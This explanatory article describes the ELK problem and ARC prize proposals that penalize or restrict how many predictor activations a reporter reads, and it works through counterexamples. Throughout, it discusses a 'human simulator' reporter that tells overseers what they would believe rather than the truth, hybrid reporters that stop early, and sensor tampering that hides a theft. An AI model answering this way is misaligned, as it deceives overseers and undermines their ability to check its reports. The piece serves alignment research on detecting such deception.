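# Penalizing reporters that read many of the predictor's activations: a family of proposals from the ELK prize

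## What problem is the penalty meant to solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions honestly about facts that the model uses internally but that people cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem in a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches how to make AI systems act as people intend. Early in 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that might solve it. Several entrants proposed penalizing the part of the model that answers questions for reading too many of the model's intermediate calculations, or restricting which ones it may read, in the hope that honest answering needs fewer of them, or different ones.

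### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a *predictor*, which takes in footage from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, then predicts the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge which predicted footage looks good, a model is trained to predict their judgments, and the system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage scores well.

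The owner can judge a forecast without understanding the plan behind it. This makes the arrangement attractive but also leaves it open to tampering. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or leaves a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, can produce footage that looks as good as footage from a plan that keeps the diamond safe, and nothing in the search favors the safe plan. Christiano and colleagues grant that more cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough planner might get around any number of sensors. They also dislike the idea of owners having to keep adding defenses against their own security system.

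ARC's alternative relies on the predictor already having the missing information. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond because a thief will put up a screen, its computation must take the screen into account somewhere, or the forecast would be right only by luck. That is enough to say the predictor "knows" about the screen. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but one of its informal criteria is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and that the model performs better as a result. ARC therefore imagines adding a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which takes a question in ordinary language ("Is the diamond still on the pedestal?") and computes an answer from the predictor's internal state.

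That internal state consists of activations. A neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output, and the activations are the values it computes along the way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model's activations as the "long lists of numbers" between the words that go in and the words that come out. In 2021 the reporter was a thought experiment, but researchers have since built similar systems. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes language models trained to take activations as input and answer free-form questions about them. Researchers used one to extract a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without ever stating it.

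### Two reporters with the same loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases that people can judge. ARC imagines a weak AI running the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy attempt at tampering. They supply questions and answers they are confident in. Training adjusts the reporter to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how bad its answers are in their judgment. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly once a stronger system runs the vault and nobody can follow what it does.

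Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned. To reason about this, ARC makes the simplifying assumption that the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second node's probabilities depend on the first node's value. For example, "the thief brings a screen" might point to "something covers the lens", which in turn points to "the footage shows a diamond". Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the early footage and the planned actions, infers everything else, and outputs the later footage. ARC assumes that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one.

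Two different reporters then fit the training data. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. In ARC's illustration, the predictor has a node for every position in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The translator finds the position that contains the diamond and checks which human value covers that position. The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the early footage, the forecast footage and the actions. It then runs inference in the human's Bayes net to work out what a person who saw that footage would believe. When a thief hides behind a perfect screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

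Training on these answers cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator. A person inferred every label from the footage and the actions, so the simulator reproduces every label. The translator reproduces a label whenever the person was right and the predictor had inferred the same fact. If the people never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answer on every training example and have the same loss. Mistakes favor the simulator, because it copies them and the translator's loss increases when it contradicts them. The cases on which the two reporters disagree are missing from the data because nobody could label them with confidence.

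Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram in which an evaluator scores the model's answers, and they consider any training method that does not favor some models over others when all perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in conditions that training did not cover, the method may produce a model that gives the evaluator's opinion instead of its own best estimate. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator.

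The theorem about perfect feedback rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. It also covers only methods that treat equally successful models alike. It doesn't cover methods that favor some of those models because of how they work inside, and penalizing the reporter for reading many of the predictor's activations is an attempt at such a method.

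### Better labels and the ontology mismatch

Before looking inside the reporter, ARC considered improving the training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits one. An observer who thinks of only three others will miss the attack, and so will a reporter that imitates this observer. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough human who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

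AI assistants might teach people the physics, but this could take far more computation than training the predictor did, and ARC wants a method that adds only a little to that amount. ARC next suggests that people adopt whatever changes to their own Bayes net give the best forecasts. But the best net for forecasting might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and a person who used it would then have no obvious way to label anything except the footage.

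ARC calls this an *ontology mismatch*: the predictor and the human divide the world into different concepts. The standard example is an AI that computes with atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that a real mismatch would be so simple, and they worry more about internal concepts that have no short description in human terms. The mismatch makes translation hard, since the correct translation between the two sets of concepts may be long and nobody knows it. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers share one set of variables, and their impossibility result still holds, so the mismatch is not the only source of difficulty.

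### A second term in the loss

ARC concluded that labels would probably not suffice and that the training objective should also depend on how the reporter computes its answers. The general form is

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × regularizer

The regularizer measures some property of the reporter other than the correctness of its answers, such as its complexity, its running time or the number of activations it reads. The constant λ sets how much that property counts, and ARC's pseudocode uses 0.1. On error-free data the direct translator and the human simulator have equal question-answering losses, so whichever has the lower regularizer has the lower total loss, however small λ is. The difficulty is finding a property on which the direct translator reliably scores lower.

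Labeling errors can make training prefer the human simulator even when the regularizer favors the direct translator. Suppose the regularizer is 3 for the translator and 5 for the simulator, and λ is 0.1. With perfect data, the total losses are 0.3 and 0.5, so training prefers the translator. If labeling errors add 0.1 to the translator's loss, its total rises to 0.4 and training still prefers it. If they add 0.3, its total is 0.6 and training prefers the simulator. In general, training prefers the translator as long as the errors add less to its loss than λ times the gap between the two regularizer scores.

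This is roughly why ARC set labeling errors aside. A regularizer that favors honesty on perfect data will also tolerate some errors, but it is hard to tell how many until someone finds such a regularizer. Raising λ increases this tolerance only up to a point, because the reporter with the lowest penalty for reading activations is one that reads none and guesses.

### The builder and the breaker

In 2021 nobody had a superhuman predictor to test a regularizer on, and ARC did not want to wait for one, so it tests strategies on paper in a game between a builder and a breaker. One researcher can play both roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, mostly by specifying how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder then describes the reporter that should emerge in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest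 one that training could produce instead. If the builder cannot find a contradiction in the breaker's story, the strategy has failed and the builder needs another.

ARC calls such a story a counterexample, and requires the failure in it to be blatant. The model must understand the question, the answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete, and the model must in some recognizable sense have worked out the truth. Disputes over whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank do not qualify.

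The standard is very low in another respect, because the breaker needs only one conceivable predictor and never has to show that the world in question is likely. Christiano and colleagues respond to the complaint that no real network is a neat Bayes net by saying that a real network might well reason this way about some things some of the time. They add that it would be odd for a method to work on messy predictors and fail on a tidy one.

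They are this strict partly because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability might break down soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. Simple imaginary cases are also much quicker to work through than experiments. But when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that a strategy fails, it means that someone has described a world in which the strategy could produce a dishonest reporter. That is weak evidence about practice, because the strategy might still work with every predictor that anyone ever builds. ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, notes that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

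### The contest

The contest opened this game to outsiders. An entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, but it did not have to solve ELK. A breaker would then need to add something new to the imagined world to defeat it.

That was still demanding, because entrants had to handle all the difficulties from the existing counterexamples at once, or argue that some were impossible or could not occur together. In the combined case, the predictor's Bayes net is vastly larger than the human's, and the breaker can make translation between them arbitrarily complicated. A single human concept may depend on a fixed fraction of all the predictor's nodes, so a penalty on reading activations would also fall heavily on the honest reporter. Simulating the human takes little compute, and a model can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Some tampering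 looks innocent beforehand, and no later action would reveal it. ARC doubted that better-designed data would be enough, so it advised entrants to "open up the black box" and put the model's structure into the loss.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for any strategy that met its standard by February 15, 2022, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or required a new idea to defeat. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won $50,000, and most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered. ARC published the main families of winning strategies alongside the counterexamples that it thought defeated them, so a prize shows only that defeating the idea took a further assumption.

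*Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the contest as mostly a way to find researchers whom ARC might hire.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) credited six people with proposals to penalize or limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads: Maria Shakhova, Jacob Hilton, Holden Karnofsky, Thane Ruthenis, Bryan Chen and Kevin Wang. Three of them appear in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covers entries from before January 14. Shakhova won $5,000 and Hilton won $10,000, and a proposal by Hilton and Holly Mandel won another $5,000. Karnofsky would have received $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. ARC announced these awards by person, not by type of proposal, and credited Karnofsky with an entry in a second family, so the amounts are a poor guide to how highly it rated this idea.

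The idea relies on the two reporters needing to read different things. The human simulator needs the observations, such as what the camera shows, because it works out what a person would conclude from them. The direct translator needs intermediate results, such as where the diamond is, that lie *upstream*, meaning earlier in the chain of computation that ends in the forecast video. A penalty on reading might therefore be larger for the simulator. ARC had already tried to exploit this difference in its own report, with a penalty based on how far down the chain the reporter reads.

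## How did ARC's report already penalize bad reporters?

The penalty on reading far down the chain was one of five regularizers that Christiano and colleagues considered. Each adds a different term to the reporter's training loss, and there is some reason to expect each term to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. For each regularizer, ARC described a world in which that reason fails, though it was less sure of some counterexamples than of others.

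| What the reporter pays for | Why the human simulator should pay more | Where that can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to contain a whole model of how people reason | The predictor's model is very large, so translating from it takes a longer description |
| Computation time | It has to run inference in the human's model for every question | That inference is easy on the training questions |
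| Using "downstream" activations | It needs the finished forecast | What people will believe is settled before what is true |
| Working with many predictors | It needs only the footage and the actions | Checking for one particular predictor is cheap |
| Inconsistency across inputs | It treats each input separately | Adjusting the answers to look consistent is cheap |

### Complexity and computation time

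A complexity penalty penalizes a reporter according to how much information it takes to describe it. ARC's pseudocode measures this by adding up the squares of the reporter's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The human simulator has to encode everything people know about how the world works, while the translator only has to encode how each human concept appears in the predictor's model. Training a separate reporter for a single question should widen the gap, because a translator would then need only a few concepts and a simulator would still need the whole human model. But the translator's complexity can keep growing with the predictor's, while the simulator's depends only on the human's model. For example, counting the people in a room takes a more complicated translation if the predictor represents the room as atoms than if it represents it as solid objects. ARC expects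 any similar measure of complexity to fail in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imagined humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its description grows in proportion to the pattern's size. A simulator stores rules for how the objects behave, and these grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler reporter.

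A penalty on computation time favors reporters that answer quickly. The simulator has to run inference in the whole human model to answer even one question, while the translator might only have to look the answer up. But in a predictor with 10 trillion nodes, the answer to almost any question may depend on so many nodes that reading them takes longer than imitating a person. The translator's remaining advantage is that it reuses inference the predictor has already done. If inference in the human's model is hard, a simulator never quite finishes it, and a better predictor saves the translator more of that work.

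That advantage disappears if the training questions require only easy inference. Extremely hard questions do not necessarily help either. Nobody can work out the contents of a well-encrypted message from the encrypted text, so both reporters could fail to answer a question about the contents. The training set would need questions that are hard for a simulator but that the predictor has answered, and translation would have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. ARC did not know how to build such a dataset but could not rule out that one exists, and said that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it.

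### Comparing predictors and inputs

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give meaningless answers with a predictor that used those nodes for something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. ARC therefore suggests a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works well with. To estimate this number, the pseudocode searches for a simpler predictor that still fits the reporter's answers, and the penalty increases with how much complexity the search removes.

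A simulator can avoid the penalty by working with only one predictor. It memorizes that predictor, checks a random detail before each answer, and gives a nonsense answer if the detail is wrong. The simulator has to memorize a lot if the predictor takes a long description, but even a huge predictor can have a short one if it applies a few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms. Two contest entries tried to repair the penalty by also penalizing any reporter that someone could easily convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that training could produce a scrambled version of the simulator, and that removing the check from it might be as hard as learning a simulator from scratch.

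The penalty on inconsistency compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and it succeeds 1% of the time. Some innocent-looking action also corrupts the camera 49% of the time, but people put the chance of tampering at 1%. After that action, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe. When the footage looks safe, a human simulator treats tampering and a successful defense as equally likely explanations. Over many inputs it reports a 25% chance of each, but almost never both together, because either one is enough to explain the footage. The translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defense, and its answers show the two events to be independent. A penalty on the simulator's odd correlation would favor the translator.

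To avoid the penalty, a reporter could start from simulated human answers and adjust them until the correlation disappears. The adjustment depends on which way people's expectations are wrong, and working that out seems to require many runs of the predictor. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter instead uses a model perhaps twice the size of the human's that exposes the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human's model, running this smaller model many times takes very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues thought their general argument against consistency checks was "very far from watertight", so they cast doubt on this penalty too without quite ruling it out.

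### Charging for how late an activation comes

The family of contest proposals developed from the remaining penalty, which depends on the order in which the predictor computes things. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious when a reporter answers a question about a diamond by relying on the forecast footage, which the predictor computes last.

They therefore let the reporter choose which activations to read and penalize it for all the computation that went into producing them. The penalty for reading the forecast footage covers running the entire predictor, while the penalty for reading an early activation covers only the few steps that lead to it. This is much like attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a neural network and preferring the outputs that branch off earliest.

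This charge has a loophole if it stands alone. The cheapest things to read are the predictor's inputs and the random draws it makes when more than one future is possible. Everything else follows from these. A reporter could read nothing else, pay almost nothing, and then redo the predictor's work for itself all the way to the forecast footage. It could then simulate a human watching that footage. ARC closes the loophole by charging for the reporter's own computation too:

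cost of an answer = computation behind the activations read + computation done by the reporter

The charge applies separately to each question, so among reporters that answer equally well, training favors the one with the lowest average cost.

The appendix to ARC's report combines both penalties into one. Its example predictor is a variational autoencoder, a model that draws a list of numbers describing what happens and then generates footage from the list. It draws the numbers one at a time, and the probabilities for each depend on the numbers before it. A program can draw each number by taking a random value from a bell curve and putting it through a fixed calculation. The bell-curve values, called noise, are then the only random part of the process.

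ARC's pseudocode gives the reporter the noise, the early footage and the planned actions, but not the finished list of activations. If the reporter needs an activation from late in the list, it has to recompute the earlier ones it depends on. A simple penalty on running time therefore penalizes the reporter both for using later activations and for the computation it does with them, so there is no need to track which activations it reads.

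### The screen that rips

The penalty looks most promising with a predictor that works through events in roughly the order they happen, as a simulation would. A translator can then answer a question about a moment once the predictor has reached it, but a human simulator needs the whole video, because something near the end might change what a viewer believes about the beginning.

In ARC's example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, steals the diamond and gets away. Much later the screen rips, and the people watching realize there has been a theft. Both reporters answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the room. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator must first determine whether anything in the rest of the video will reveal it.

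To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the predictor uses 100 units of computation for each minute of a ten-minute video, the theft happens in minute three, and the screen rips in minute nine. The translator uses about 300 units, plus the computation needed for translating. The simulator uses at least 900, plus the computation needed for inference in the human's model. Because the rip lets people label this case correctly, the case can go into the training set, where it favors the honest reporter.

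Enlarging the predictor defeated the complexity penalty because it made translation harder without changing the simulator's task. Under this penalty, a larger predictor also raises the simulator's penalty, because the simulator needs the predictor to get its footage. To defeat it, the breaker needs a reporter that can predict a human's opinion without first getting the footage.

### When belief is settled before the truth

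If the predictor is enormous, each further node takes a lot of computation. A reporter then does best to work forward gradually from the beginning of the computation and stop when more work would improve its answer too little to justify the extra computation. It can also save a lot of computation by looking for arguments that the answer is already settled. Such an argument could be as simple as the result of a rougher, faster simulation that sometimes gives a confident enough answer to decide the matter.

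An honest reporter asked whether the diamond will be in the room could look for any argument that it will be, and say "yes" when it finds one. But training can favor a reporter that also says "yes" when it finds an argument that people will think the diamond is there, whether or not it is. This reporter can stop at any argument the honest one could use, and at others the honest one couldn't. On training data without errors, what the human believes is also true, so the shortcut never produces a wrong answer there.

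The shortcut only has to save enough computation on the training set to offset the extra searching. In one training example, a thief could freeze the camera's picture and then give up. People label the diamond safe, and they are right. The reporter with the shortcut can answer when the picture freezes, while the honest one has to keep going until the thief gives up. Christiano and colleagues point out an even quicker rule, answering "yes" once the human is very unlikely to feel very confident that the diamond is gone.

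The shortcut fails with a more competent robber. Before touching the diamond, he tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. He has made sure that no human will ever find a clue, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do it undetected. At that point it is still unclear whether he will steal it, but it is already clear that people won't believe he has. The reporter with the shortcut stops there and says that the diamond is safe. If the robber then takes it, that answer is false, even though the predictor goes on to work out the theft.

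Robbers like this may be rare, but ARC notes that the SmartVault's own actions could do the same tampering, and that the system might choose those actions because no other tampering gets past the reporter. A search through many plans for high-scoring ones is likely to find plans that the reporter misjudges, so a mistake that is rare among ordinary inputs could be common among the selected plans.

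The reporter in this counterexample does more than simulate a human, however. When it cannot tell early on what people will believe, it may still have to translate, so it has to contain much of the honest reporter. ARC found this encouraging and suggested extracting the useful part through *imitative generalization*, which searches for information that helps a person do a task instead of training a model to do the task directly. A person with AI assistance would try to score well under the penalty using whatever information helped, including a translator and any shortcuts. To get the truth, the same person would use the translator without the shortcuts. This requires the information to be in a form people can use, which may take a lot of resources. ARC also thought there was less than a 50% chance of improving its penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to work like the one in this counterexample.

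### From how late to how much

The Alignment Research Center had listed the problem illustrated by the competent robber among those a new proposal should handle, even when the people being fooled have AI assistance. Contest entrants therefore had to address it from the start.

The entries that penalized reading too many activations kept ARC's observation that the two reporters need different parts of the predictor, but changed the penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty grows with the number of activations the reporter reads, however late the predictor computes them. Other versions limit which activations the reporter can see, or penalize it according to how much those activations reveal about the footage.

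Penalizing late activations and penalizing the number of activations can rank reporters in opposite orders. ARC's penalty is higher for reading one activation from the end of the computation than for reading a thousand from the first step, while a count penalizes the thousand more. A count could therefore help even when the predictor doesn't work through events in order, provided that honest answers need fewer activations than a simulated human opinion does. It also requires someone to track what the reporter reads, which ARC's penalty on running time does not.

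If the reporter can choose what to read as it goes along, the competent robber remains a problem. The activations that describe the altered camera may be enough to determine what people will believe, while the truth also depends on activations that describe what the robber does next. The dishonest answer then requires less reading as well as less waiting. The Alignment Research Center called this "almost exactly the same counterexample" as the one in its report, so it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of the entries also had other components, and defeating those took a more complicated counterexample.

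## How do the proposed setups work, and how can each fail?

A human simulator needs to read the forecast footage, while a direct translator needs only the upstream results that bear on the question. Without a penalty or limit on reading, this difference has no effect on training. Each proposal therefore adds one, in the hope that it hurts the simulator more than the translator.

### Four ways to limit reading

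The Alignment Research Center described four setups in its summary of the winning entries. The simplest penalizes the reporter for every activation it reads:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × number of activations read

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator reads 12 activations to answer a question about the diamond, while the simulator reads 400 to recover the footage. If λ is 0.001, the translator's penalty is 0.012 and the simulator's is 0.4. Both answer the training questions correctly, so the translator has the lower total loss and training favors it.

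A count treats all activations alike, although some reveal far more about the footage than others. Another setup bases the penalty on what the activations reveal. A second model, the reconstructor, receives the same activations that the reporter read and tries to predict parts of the observations from them, such as a patch of the final frame. The penalty rises with its accuracy:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × reconstructor's success

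This setup could help a translator that has to read thousands of activations, as long as those activations reveal little about the video. It could also penalize a simulator that reads only a few activations that summarize the whole video. The reconstructor probably has to be about as capable as the reporter, because otherwise a simulator could read the video in a form that the reconstructor cannot decode.

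Some entrants proposed changing the reporter's architecture so that it must do much of its computation with access to only a small portion of the activations. For example, the first eight of its ten layers might receive 12 activations, and the last two might receive everything. A simulator needs the footage before it can reason about it, so it would have to fit all of that reasoning into the last two layers. A translator could do most of its computation in the first eight layers if they received the right 12 activations.

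The remaining setup trains many reporters and gives each one a random subset of the activations. Some subsets might contain everything the translator needs but not everything the simulator needs. The hope is that at least some reporters trained on such subsets will answer honestly.

Many entries blended these ideas, so ARC organized its objections by how the activations the reporter reads are chosen. The reporter may choose them separately for each scene, the designers may fix a set for each question, or the activations may be picked at random. The restricted architecture can work in any of these ways, and ARC gave no separate counterexample for it.

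ARC left it to entrants to publish their own proposals and listed the winners without identifying who proposed which setup. In the comments under *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest and said he had not found solutions he was "excited about for substantive progress on alignment". His remark covers his entries in both families.

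### When the reporter chooses what to read

The most flexible setup lets the reporter choose which activations to read. If a thief puts the diamond in a bag, the reporter can read the activations that show where the bag goes, and it can skip them in scenes without a thief. But it can also stop reading as soon as it has enough information to match the human's answer.

To continue the illustration, suppose that in some training scenes 3 activations are enough to establish that people will believe the diamond is safe. Call the share of such scenes p, and suppose the diamond really is safe in all of them. A hybrid reporter checks these 3 activations first. If they show that people will believe the diamond is safe, it answers "safe" and stops. Otherwise it reads the translator's 12 activations and answers honestly, having read 15 in total. Its average is

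3p + 15(1 − p) = 3 + 12(1 − p)

The translator reads 12 activations every time, so the hybrid reads fewer on average when p is greater than 1/4. If p is 1/2, the hybrid averages 9, so training favors it. If p is 1/10, the hybrid averages 13.8, so training favors the translator.

The hybrid never makes a mistake in training, but it gives a false answer when someone tampers with the camera to hide a theft, because the 3 activations still show that people will believe the diamond is safe. The predictor's other activations may fully represent the theft, but the reporter stops before reading them.

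More generally, if the check reads c activations and translation reads t, the hybrid reads fewer on average than translation alone when p is greater than c/t. The harder translation is, the less often the shortcut has to work. With a 3-activation check and a translation that reads 1,200, it has to work in more than 1 training scene in 400. The hybrid reads even fewer if the 3 activations are among the 12 that the translator reads anyway. It then averages 12 − 9p, which is below 12 for any p above zero.

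Changing λ does not help, because the two reporters have the same question-answering loss. Correctly labeled scenes in which the shortcut fails would help, since each would increase the hybrid's loss. But people would have to know about the theft to label them correctly, and entrants had to allow for tampering that nobody can detect. Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's announcement, the actions behind such tampering might also not resemble those behind detectable tampering in any way people could recognize. Training on detectable tampering might therefore teach the reporter nothing about the undetectable kind.

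A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's announcement noted that ARC's counterexample to penalizing downstream activations seemed to require tampering in the training data. The commenter wanted a version without it, because alignment would be much easier if it only required keeping such tampering out. The hybrid can work without tampering in the training data. Suppose the 3 activations summarize the final frame as "diamond in view, nothing unusual". If nobody tampers with the camera during training, that summary is always right. ARC's earlier penalty on downstream activations would be high for this shortcut, because the predictor computes the final frame last. A plain count of activations read rises by only 3, so in this case it doesn't provide the protection that ARC's penalty did.

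The reconstructor setup has the same weakness, because some activations can determine what people will believe while revealing little about the footage. For example, an activation might record only that nothing on camera will alarm the owner, which barely helps to predict the color of any particular pixel. The truth about the diamond, by contrast, often helps to predict what the camera will show. Suppose the translator's activations let the reconstructor predict 5% of the variation in the footage, the activations behind the shortcut let it predict 2%, and the two together let it predict 7%. The hybrid's average score is then 2% + 5% × (1 − p), which is below the translator's 5% when p exceeds 2/5. This is the earlier calculation, with information about the footage in place of the number of activations.

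Whether such entries deserved a prize depended on whether this counterexample was new. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already listed worlds in which a model can predict people's beliefs before it computes the truth. A penalty on the number of activations read fails in worlds where *fewer* activations determine the belief than determine the truth. These assumptions differ because a belief might depend on ten thousand early activations or on only three late ones. ARC granted that the counterexamples are "not technically the same" but considered their structure identical. It rarely had to settle whether the difference mattered, because most entries qualified through their other components. ARC also acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" across the contest, so a prize in this family is weak evidence that counting activations was an advance.

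### A fixed set for each question

The hybrid gains its advantage by stopping early, which it cannot do if the reporter must use the same small set of activations every time it answers a given question. The hybrid's set would need the 3 activations for the shortcut and the 12 for translation, so it would be penalized for 15 activations in every scene, while the translator would be penalized for 12. If the 3 are among the 12, the two reporters would receive the same penalty.

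The hope is that a small set is enough for many questions, as it can be in ARC's Game of Life example. The people in that example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, but they recognize a moving object that corresponds to a glider. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that fits in a three-by-three square and moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sample question from Christiano and colleagues is where such an object, at (4, 10) at step 30, will be at step 34. The answer is (5, 11).

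To check that answer, a translator reads the cells around (5, 11) at step 34 and compares them with the pattern. If the predictor holds many possible histories of the grid, each with a probability, the translator reads the same nine cells in each history and adds up the probabilities of those where the pattern appears. A simulator has to extract the block totals for the entire run and work out which objects could have produced them. Restricting the reporter to a fixed neighborhood in space and time would therefore allow translation and make simulation very difficult.

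However, the neighborhood is small only because gliders are small. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations become coarser as the objects grow, so with very large objects a translator might read a million cells while a simulator reads a few thousand totals. Some questions require reading many activations even when the objects are small. If the predictor has a node for each position in the vault, a translator can tell whether the diamond is on the pedestal by reading the nodes around it, but finding a missing diamond could require reading the nodes for every position.

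In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, claims have no predictable locations. The predictor keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position on the list might depend on which other facts the predictor recorded first, or on details so minor that the position is essentially random. The claim that a thief has the diamond might be in slot 212 in one scene and slot 7,450 in another, because in the second scene the predictor first recorded a long series of claims about a truck outside.

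Suppose there are 10,000 slots and the claim is equally likely to be in any of them. A reporter restricted to 12 fixed slots would find it in about 1 scene in 830. To find it every time, the reporter would need access to all 10,000, which would remove the restriction. The simulator can always find the footage, because the predictor must output its forecast where the rest of the system can find it. Restricting the reporter to fixed slots could therefore make translation impossible while leaving simulation easy.

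An index would solve the translator's problem, because the translator could read an entry that gives the claim's location and then go to that slot. But this is adaptive choice again, which allows the hybrid to stop early. ARC concluded that reporters seem to need adaptive choice, which exposes them to the earlier counterexample.

This predictor is less tidy than the Bayes nets in most of ARC's examples, but the contest announcement says that ARC also tests strategies against predictors that make deductions from premises generated by a neural network. A language model that writes notes before answering works somewhat like this, since where a fact appears in the notes depends on what the model wrote before it. ARC raised the same objection to another prize-winning strategy, which changes the predictor's state and checks whether the reporter's answers still make sense. That strategy is also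 much easier to carry out if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables. A separate family of winning proposals compresses the predictor's state, which avoids having to know in advance where each fact is.

### Random subsets

Training many reporters on random subsets avoids having to choose a good set in advance. If each activation stays in the subset with probability r, independently of the others, then a reporter that needs k particular activations gets all of them with probability

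r^k

Take the original sizes, 12 activations for the translator and 400 for the simulator, and let r be 0.5. About 1 subset in 4,096 contains all 12 of the translator's activations. Fewer than 1 in 10^120 contain all 400 of the simulator's, so practically every subset that allows translation rules out simulation. Training 20,000 reporters would give about a 99% chance that at least one gets a subset that allows translation. Random selection would also work against the hybrid. If the 3 activations behind its shortcut are separate from the translator's 12, only one in eight of the subsets that contain the 12 would also contain all 3.

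ARC thought that getting even one direct translator into an ensemble would provide most of the benefit, although a majority vote could easily override its answers. ARC also warned that selecting reporters for agreement tends to favor simulators if training already favors them.

The counterexample is the reverse case, in which simulators need far fewer activations than translators. ARC argued that "with high probability" every subset that allows translation then also allows simulation. In the list of claims, for example, a translator that reads a fixed subset might need every slot where the relevant claim could be, while a simulator might need only a compact summary of the forecast footage.

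Suppose the translator needs 4,000 activations and the simulator 12. The translator will almost never have all it needs unless the subsets contain nearly every activation, so let r be 0.999. About 1.8% of subsets then allow translation, and about 98.8% of those also allow simulation. The other 1.2% allow only translation. They make up about 1 in 4,600 of all subsets, nearly as many as with the original sizes. A large ensemble would therefore still contain some, so reversing the sizes does not by itself make "every subset" a safe claim.

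A much larger gap between the numbers of activations the simulator and the translator need would defeat the ensemble. With the best choice of r, the share of subsets that allow only translation is roughly the number the simulator needs divided by 2.7 times the number the translator needs. If the simulator needs 12 and the translator needs 4,000, that share is about 1 in 900. If the translator needs 4 billion, it is about 1 in 900 million. ARC's rules let the breaker make the predictor as large as necessary, so for an ensemble of any given size, some world will defeat it.

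Redundancy has a similar effect with a much smaller gap. Suppose the predictor holds two interchangeable copies of each activation the simulator needs, which is plausible because consecutive video frames repeat much of the same information. The simulator is then blocked only if the subset omits both copies of at least one activation.

| Activations needed | r | Subsets that allow translation | Share of those that also allow simulation | Subsets that allow only translation |
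|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator 12, simulator 400 | 0.5 | 1 in 4,096 | Almost none | 1 in 4,096 |
| Translator 4,000, simulator 12 | 0.999 | 1 in 55 | 98.8% | 1 in 4,600 |
| The same, with two copies of each activation the simulator needs | 0.999 | 1 in 55 | 99.999% | 1 in 4.6 million |

These figures rest on the assumption that a reporter is useless if it lacks even one activation, which is too strict. In the second row, a subset that blocks the simulator usually omits only one of the 12 activations, which the simulator may be able to guess. As ARC pointed out about proposals that hide parts of the input, a simulator can choose the best answer given its uncertainty, using the fact that people were confident enough to label the example. A translator might also work with some activations missing, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

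The designers could deal with the copies by dropping activations more carefully. For example, they could remove everything the predictor computes after a randomly chosen point, which would remove every copy of the finished footage at once. ARC thought that such patterns might work somewhat better but still be open to the same counterexamples. If a robber has already tampered with the camera by that point but has not yet taken the diamond, the remaining activations may be enough to predict what people will believe, but not whether he will take the diamond.

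## Could the penalty help outside the worst case?

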